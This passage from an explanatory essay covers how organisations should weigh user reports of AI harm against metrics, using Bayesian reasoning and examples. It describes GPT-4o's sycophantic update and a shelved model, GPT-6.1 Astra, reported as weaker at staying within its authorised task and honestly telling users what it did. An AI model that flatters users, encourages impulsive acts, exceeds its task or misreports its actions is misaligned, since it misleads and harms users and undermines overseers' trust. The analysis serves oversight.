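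The caseworker can't be expected to know which version of the software wrote the draft, so the office should use the case number to look it up and attach it to the report, along with the claimant's documents, the draft and the final letter. The office must keep these records long enough to do this. Without them, nobody can tell whether an update caused a problem or fixed it, which was the main disagreement between Waymo and the Austin school district.

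Someone then has to remove duplicate reports and group the rest by type of error, software version and kind of claimant affected. The methods for testing whether a group reports too often apply at this stage. Software can sort the reports first, but a person should read a sample, because a program can leave clear safety problems ungrouped, as happened with the doctors' comments on their AI scribe. Dai and colleagues suggest that publishing summaries as reports arrive might encourage more people to take part. But people who see a summary first might describe their own experience in terms of whatever is at the top of the list, so it would be safer to show it only after they have sent a report.

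The office should decide in advance what pattern will start an investigation and who can suspend the system. Amsterdam's Participation Council could only advise. If the reports concerned back pay, an investigator would check the cases of all 150 claimants who had received it. The investigator should not belong to the team that chose the software. None of this needs a large staff. Sorting 130 reports a month at 20 minutes each would take about 43 hours, roughly a quarter of one employee's time, and the investigations would add to that.

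Finally, the office should tell whoever made the report what it found, even if it found nothing wrong. Caseworkers who heard nothing back would learn that a single report adds nothing, as many doctors already believe about side effects. The office should tell the caseworker that her reports led it to reopen 150 cases, and underpaid claimants should get their money whether or not they complained.

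## How should a report be weighed against a dashboard that disagrees?

An office that collects reports well will eventually receive some that contradict its own figures. OpenAI faced such a conflict in April 2025, when it was about to update GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT. The test results were good, but some staff who had tried the new version thought something was wrong with it. OpenAI released the update and withdrew it within days.

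### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how the company reviewed the update. Offline evaluations, which score a model's answers to prepared questions, "generally looked good". The company also ran an *A/B test*, in which a small number of users get the new version and their ratings and habits are compared with other users'. Those users seemed to like it. Some experienced staff who spent time talking to the model said that it "felt" slightly off. OpenAI had no test for *sycophancy*, a chatbot's tendency to flatter people and agree with them, so it had to weigh a vague feeling against good numbers, and it went with the numbers.

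OpenAI finished the rollout on Friday 25 April. Users soon complained of absurd flattery. The update also encouraged people's anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring an earlier version on Monday. It later said that launching the update was "the wrong call" and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics. It promised to block future launches on the basis of qualitative signals if necessary, "even when metrics like A/B testing look good".

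The testers' warning may have been more specific than OpenAI's account suggests. OpenAI says its hands-on testing had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. But in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, three employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) that the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone had set up a chat channel to discuss sycophancy.

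The testers were employees who designed models, not affected people. Some users had unintentionally given an earlier warning. In March, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and other company leaders received a stream of emails from people who said ChatGPT understood them as nobody ever had and was explaining the mysteries of the universe. Altman asked colleagues to look into it. The senders were delighted, so only a reader who found that delight worrying would have taken the emails as a warning.

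User feedback also helped cause the fault. OpenAI had added a training reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons, and people sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. The company believes this and other changes weakened the main reward, which had been limiting sycophancy. A thumbs-up shows that someone liked an answer, but people may also like answers that mislead them.

Hindsight also makes it easier to side with the testers. OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and it has not said how many of the others felt slightly off to someone. If the testers had doubts about every update, their doubts about this one carried no information.

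Restoring the previous version did not solve the problem either. Altman wrote that "the last couple of" updates had been too sycophantic, and the restored version was one of them. GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o as the default in August, and OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026, saying that fewer people were using it. The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* cites a Wall Street Journal report that officials had also found the model's potential for harm difficult to contain.

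### Has OpenAI kept its promise?

OpenAI now has a metric for what the testers vaguely felt. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives sycophancy scores of 0.145 for GPT-4o and 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, where lower is better. In early A/B tests, sycophancy was 69% less common among free users and 75% less common among paying ones. This fulfils a separate promise to test for sycophancy before each launch, but the harder promise concerns the next problem, which nobody has a metric for yet.

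A launch that OpenAI cancelled in September 2026 doesn't test the harder promise, because the metrics supported the decision. The model, GPT-6.1 Astra, was due for release in October. IANS's *OpenAI shelves new model after safety tests* (2026) quotes Saachi Jain, the head of safety systems, as saying the model "didn't quite meet the bar" for staying within its authorised task and telling users what it had done. Kanchwala's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'* reports that it had performed worse than its predecessor in two evaluations of these points.

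GPT-5.2, released in December 2025, is also a weak test. *OpenAI fires back at Google with GPT-5.2 after 'code red' memo* says some employees reportedly asked for more time to improve the model, but it mentions no worry about how the model behaved. OpenAI told Fortune (2025) that it had been building the model for many months and that "alpha customers", including the legal AI company Harvey and the note-taking app Notion, had tested it for several weeks. Testing by companies like these is unlikely to reveal harm to users such as lonely teenagers.

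No public case shows OpenAI blocking a launch because of qualitative signals when its metrics looked good. This is only weak evidence that it has broken its promise, because a postponed launch might never be reported. But the company's incentives have not changed much. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT declared a "Code Orange" over competition and linked to a memo whose goals included 5% more daily users by the end of the year. Futurism's *Sweating AI Bullets* reports that in December Altman wanted to make "better use of user signals".

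### How much does a green dashboard count?

A green dashboard is evidence against a report only to the extent that the dashboard would have turned red if the harm were real. If the dashboard could not have detected the harm, its green status is no evidence about whether the harm occurred.

The *likelihood ratio* is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is if the harm is real than if it is not. In the benefits office, caseworkers flagged 60 of the 200 wrong drafts (30%) and 40 of the 9,800 correct ones (0.4%), so a flag is more than 70 times as likely on a wrong draft as on a correct one. Unlike the share of flags that are correct, this ratio stays about the same when wrong drafts become rarer.

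Suppose that several caseworkers report a fault in the software while the dashboard stays green. Before they wrote in, the office thought there was a 10% chance of such a fault (the *prior probability*). Reports like theirs are four times as likely when there is a fault as when there isn't, and the dashboard turns red by mistake 5% of the time when there is no fault. The table shows 1,000 situations of this kind, assuming that such reports arrive in 80% of the cases with a fault and 20% of those without. Any two percentages in the same ratio would give the same probabilities.

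| | Fault is real | No fault | Chance that the fault is real |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 100 | 900 | 10% |
| Reports arrive | 80 | 180 | 31% |
| Reports arrive, and a dashboard that catches 20% of such faults stays green | 64 | 171 | 27% |
| Reports arrive, and a dashboard that catches 95% of such faults stays green | 4 | 171 | 2% |

The same calculation is quicker with odds. A probability of 10% is odds of 1 to 9, and each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by its likelihood ratio:

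1/9 × 4 × (0.80 ÷ 0.95) = 0.37, or a probability of 27%

1/9 × 4 × (0.05 ÷ 0.95) = 0.023, or a probability of 2%

The figure in brackets is the likelihood ratio of a green dashboard. For a weak dashboard this ratio is close to one, so a green reading barely changes the odds of harm, while a green reading from a strong dashboard can outweigh the reports.

A dashboard can detect some faults well and others poorly. In the earlier example, the agency's monthly audit leads to an investigation in about 3% of normal months, and in only 8% of months after the update that harms farm workers. If caseworkers report that fault and the audit stays green, the probability that the fault is real falls from 31% to 30%. Six green months in a row would lower it only to 24%. But if caseworkers report that an update has doubled everyone's error rate, to 4%, the audit would catch that fault about 97% of the time,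 so one green month would reduce the probability to about 1%.

An operator can often test whether its dashboard would show a reported problem. The benefits office could copy last month's files, insert the reported back-pay mistake into 30% of the back-pay drafts, and see whether any figure on the dashboard changes enough for someone to notice. If none does, the manager should stop answering the caseworkers with the 2% error rate.

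A good test result can even be evidence for the fault. Suppose 90% of updates that flatter users do well in A/B tests, compared with 60% of other updates. A good result would then have a likelihood ratio of 1.5 and raise the probability of sycophancy from 31% to 40%. These numbers are invented, but OpenAI's A/B test had this weakness because it measured whether people liked the model, and people tend to like flattery.

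### When the evidence overlaps

Multiplying the ratios assumes that the reports and the dashboard are *independent* once we know whether the fault is real. The dashboard must be just as likely to catch a real fault whether or not people report it, and just as likely to stay green when there is no fault, whether or not people report one.

A dashboard's overall sensitivity often doesn't apply to the fault that people have reported. Caseworkers are best at noticing faults that affect a small group, which are the faults an overall error rate is least likely to show. A dashboard might catch 95% of all past faults but only 20% of those concentrated in a small group. If people report a fault of this kind and the dashboard shows nothing, a manager who uses the 95% figure will put the probability of a fault at 2%. The manager should instead use the dashboard's sensitivity to the kind of fault reported,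 here 20%, which gives a probability of 27%.

Reports can also overlap with each other. If a second group of caseworkers in another county reports the same fault without having heard of the first report, the office can multiply the odds by four again, which raises the probability from 31% to 64%. If the second group is repeating what it heard at a training day, the probability stays at 31%. The investigator should therefore ask each person how they came to suspect the problem. A dashboard can also include the reports themselves, for example in a count of complaints, and an office that treats a rise in that count as confirmation of the reports is counting them twice.

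### When is the evidence strong enough to act?

A 27% chance means the fault probably isn't real, but it may still be worth acting on. Acting is worthwhile when the probability of the fault, multiplied by the harm that acting would prevent, is greater than the cost of acting. If the harm is twenty times the cost, the threshold is 5%, so the office should act at 27% but not at 2%.

Acting on a report can mean anything from opening a file to switching off the software, and each action has its own threshold. Suppose the back-pay fault, if real, costs claimants £20,000 a month. This figure and the costs below are invented.

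| Response | Cost | Worthwhile above |
|---|---|---|
| Look: read the reported drafts and the documents behind them | £100 | 0.5% |
| Sample: check 50 of the month's 150 back-pay cases | £1,000 | 5% |
| Restrict: have staff write the back-pay decisions for a month | £4,000 | 20% |
| Stop: have staff write all 10,000 decisions for a month | £200,000 | Never |

Someone should almost always look into the report, since a 0.5% chance of a real fault is enough to justify it. Stopping the whole system is never worthwhile for this fault, even if the office is certain the fault is real, because staff can handle the back-pay cases separately. Stopping the system makes sense for a fault that could affect anyone, or one that could kill somebody before the office finds out who is at risk.

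The table counts all £20,000 as avoidable, but claimants keep losing money while the office checks. Suppose checking the sample takes a week, a quarter of the month. At a probability of 27%, doing nothing costs an average of about £5,400 over the month, and restricting the software for the whole month costs £4,000. If the office checks first and restricts the software only if it finds the fault, the average is about £3,200. The cheapest plan, at about £2,800, is to restrict the software at once, check during that week, and lift the restriction if the cases are fine. At 2%, the same plan would cost about £2,100, compared with less than £500 for doing nothing, so the office should only read the reported drafts.

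The check would be reliable. If the fault is real and causes wrong decisions in 30% of back-pay cases, a sample of 50 such cases should contain about 15 wrong decisions. If back-pay cases go wrong no more often than others, it should contain about one. An office that treated five or more wrong decisions as confirmation would be misled less than once in 200 times, whether or not the fault is real.

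A developer has particularly little to lose by waiting if it hasn't launched yet. OpenAI could have kept the existing GPT-4o for another few weeks while it wrote a test for sycophancy. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users then, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so a fault that seriously harmed one user in 100,000 would have harmed 5,000 people. With so many people at risk and so little lost by waiting, a modest probability of such a fault should have been enough to delay the launch.

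The calculation also depends on how much weight the manager gives to claimants' losses, because the office pays for the check but claimants suffer the harm. A manager who gives those losses a quarter of their real weight will raise the threshold for checking a sample from 5% to 20%, perhaps without noticing.

### Aren't the probabilities just guesses?

The prior of 10% and the ratio of four are both guesses, and a manager who wants to ignore the reports could choose lower ones. But the decision is often the same across a wide range of guesses. With the weak dashboard, a sceptic who starts at 2% ends at 6%, and a pessimist who starts at 30% ends at 59%. Both end above the 5% threshold, so both should check a sample, as should anyone who starts above about 1.5%. With the strong dashboard, only someone who starts above 20% should check one. The two sides can therefore often stop arguing about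 the prior and find out how good the dashboard is.

Records of past investigations make it easier to estimate how likely a new report is to be right. American health agencies confirmed 13% of the suspected cancer clusters they investigated, which is a sensible starting estimate for the next one. An office that writes down its estimate before each investigation, and the result afterwards, will know after a few dozen cases whether it tends to be too sceptical. Recording the estimate first also makes it harder for a manager to pick a convenient number later.

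Some people send false reports on purpose. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million public comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality rules, which required internet providers to treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. A campaign funded by broadband companies had submitted millions in people's names without their consent, and a 19-year-old student had submitted more than seven million opposing the repeal. Chatbots can now word each fake comment differently.

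If a campaign would send 10,000 reports whether or not the fault is real, the reports have a likelihood ratio of one, so they are not evidence of the fault, and a million more like them wouldn't be either. An office that ties each report to a case number can check a random sample of 20 to see whether any are genuine. This is harder for a chatbot company, because an anonymous user can produce a bad conversation on purpose.

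### What a false alarm can cost

The scare over the measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine shows how much harm a false alarm can do. In 1998, the British doctor Andrew Wakefield and colleagues published a paper in The Lancet about 12 children with bowel problems and developmental disorders, most of them autism. The parents or doctors of eight of the children linked the start of the behavioural symptoms to the vaccine. Large studies later found no connection, and the journal retracted the paper in 2010 after an inquiry found serious misconduct.

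By then, many parents had refused the vaccine. The share of two-year-olds in England who had received it fell from about 92% in the mid-1990s to about 80% in 2003–04. England and Wales had 56 confirmed cases of measles in 1998 and more than 1,300 in 2008. Some of the people at risk, such as babies too young for the vaccine, had no part in the decision.

The parents were probably right about when they first noticed the symptoms. But children receive the vaccine at about the age when signs of autism often appear. Suppose 600,000 toddlers are vaccinated each year, one in 200 is autistic, and parents first notice the signs at a random time in the following 12 months. About 250 families a year would then, by coincidence, notice the signs within a month of the injection. Eight such reports are therefore almost as likely if the vaccine is harmless as if it causes autism, so their likelihood ratio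 is close to one.

The harm from acting on a report was also very different from that in the benefits office, because stopping a vaccine exposes children to a dangerous disease. If stopping did half as much harm as the suspected side effect, the threshold for stopping would be 50% rather than 5%. Investigating still did little harm, and researchers were right to do it.

False alarms about AI can also hurt people. A hospital that switches off a sepsis alert may treat some patients later, and a city that bans robotaxis to protect children at bus stops may put passengers into cars that crash more often. Caseworkers who have twice gone back to writing decisions by hand because of false alarms will also be slower to report the next fault.

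### Claims that need no rate

Some complaints do not depend on how often a problem occurs. Australia's Robodebt scheme would have been unlawful even if most of the debts it calculated by averaging income had been correct. A low error rate would not have been a defence against Terry Carney's tribunal ruling, which was about what the government had to prove. A woman whose likeness is used in AI-generated sexual images without her consent also has a complaint, even if this has happened to nobody else.

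Weighing total harms against total benefits can go badly wrong when a report disagrees with a dashboard. If a system saves 10,000 people an hour each and humiliates one person, the total benefit may be greater than the harm, but most people would not accept that as a justification to the person humiliated. Rights exist partly to prevent people from being harmed in this way for the benefit of others.

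Evidence still matters for deciding whether the event took place. If a claimant says that software refused her without any human review, the office can check. A court, a regulator or an elected body also has to decide whether the right exists. People can be wrong about that too, and without such a decision anyone could avoid an awkward comparison by calling their complaint a matter of dignity. A statistician can then find out how many other people the office owes a remedy.

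### Who should be able to stop the system?

Everything so far leaves the decision with the operator, who usually has reasons to keep the system running. Jackson (2026) argues in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, an article for the newsletter Transformer, that OpenAI probably made the right decision about GPT-6.1 Astra but should not have been the one to make it. A company that delays a model loses customers to its rivals, and the next company may choose differently. Jackson wants governments to assess models before release. Another option is to give affected people the power to halt a system.

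Workers already have such powers elsewhere. On Toyota's assembly lines, anyone who sees a defect can pull a cord to call a team leader. The line stops only if they can't solve the problem before the car reaches the end of that work station. Under Australia's model safety laws, workers elect health and safety representatives. Once trained, these representatives can direct colleagues to stop work that exposes them to a serious and immediate risk, though they normally have to consult the employer first.

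The best argument for giving affected people the power to halt a system is that officials would then have to produce the evidence. Robodebt's recipients had to prove the government wrong while the scheme kept running. If they could have suspended it, officials would have had to show that income averaging worked before sending another bill. With such a power, Amsterdam's Participation Council could have ended the city's fraud model 20 months sooner. A halt also protects people during an investigation, and it works for complaints about rights, which no probability would settle.

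When many people can each halt a system, mistaken halts will be quite frequent. Suppose 200 caseworkers can each halt the benefits software, and each does so wrongly once in ten years. The software would then stop without good reason 20 times a year, and each time other claimants would wait longer for their money without having been consulted. If a halt required three caseworkers to call for it in the same week, mistaken halts would fall to about one every three years, provided the caseworkers didn't persuade one another. But a real fault seen by only one of them would continue for longer.

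It is also unclear who should have the power to switch a system off. The caseworkers are easy to identify, but a chatbot has hundreds of millions of users, and many would object if a few strangers could do it. Some users complained that GPT-5 was colder than the model it replaced, and felt they had lost a friend. Their wishes conflict with those of relatives who saw what the earlier model did.

A narrow power to pause the software avoids much of this. Three caseworkers could suspend it for back-pay cases only, for one week, while someone outside the team that runs it checks a sample. The office would then decide on the evidence. This plan also cost least when the probability was 27%, so the caseworkers would often be doing what a careful manager would have chosen. If they were wrong, the week would cost the office about £2,000, including the check. A week without a vaccine or a sepsis alert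 could lead to deaths, so nobody should be able to suspend one for everyone else based on a few reports. A nurse should still be able to refuse to act on an alert when she can see that the treatment would harm her patient.
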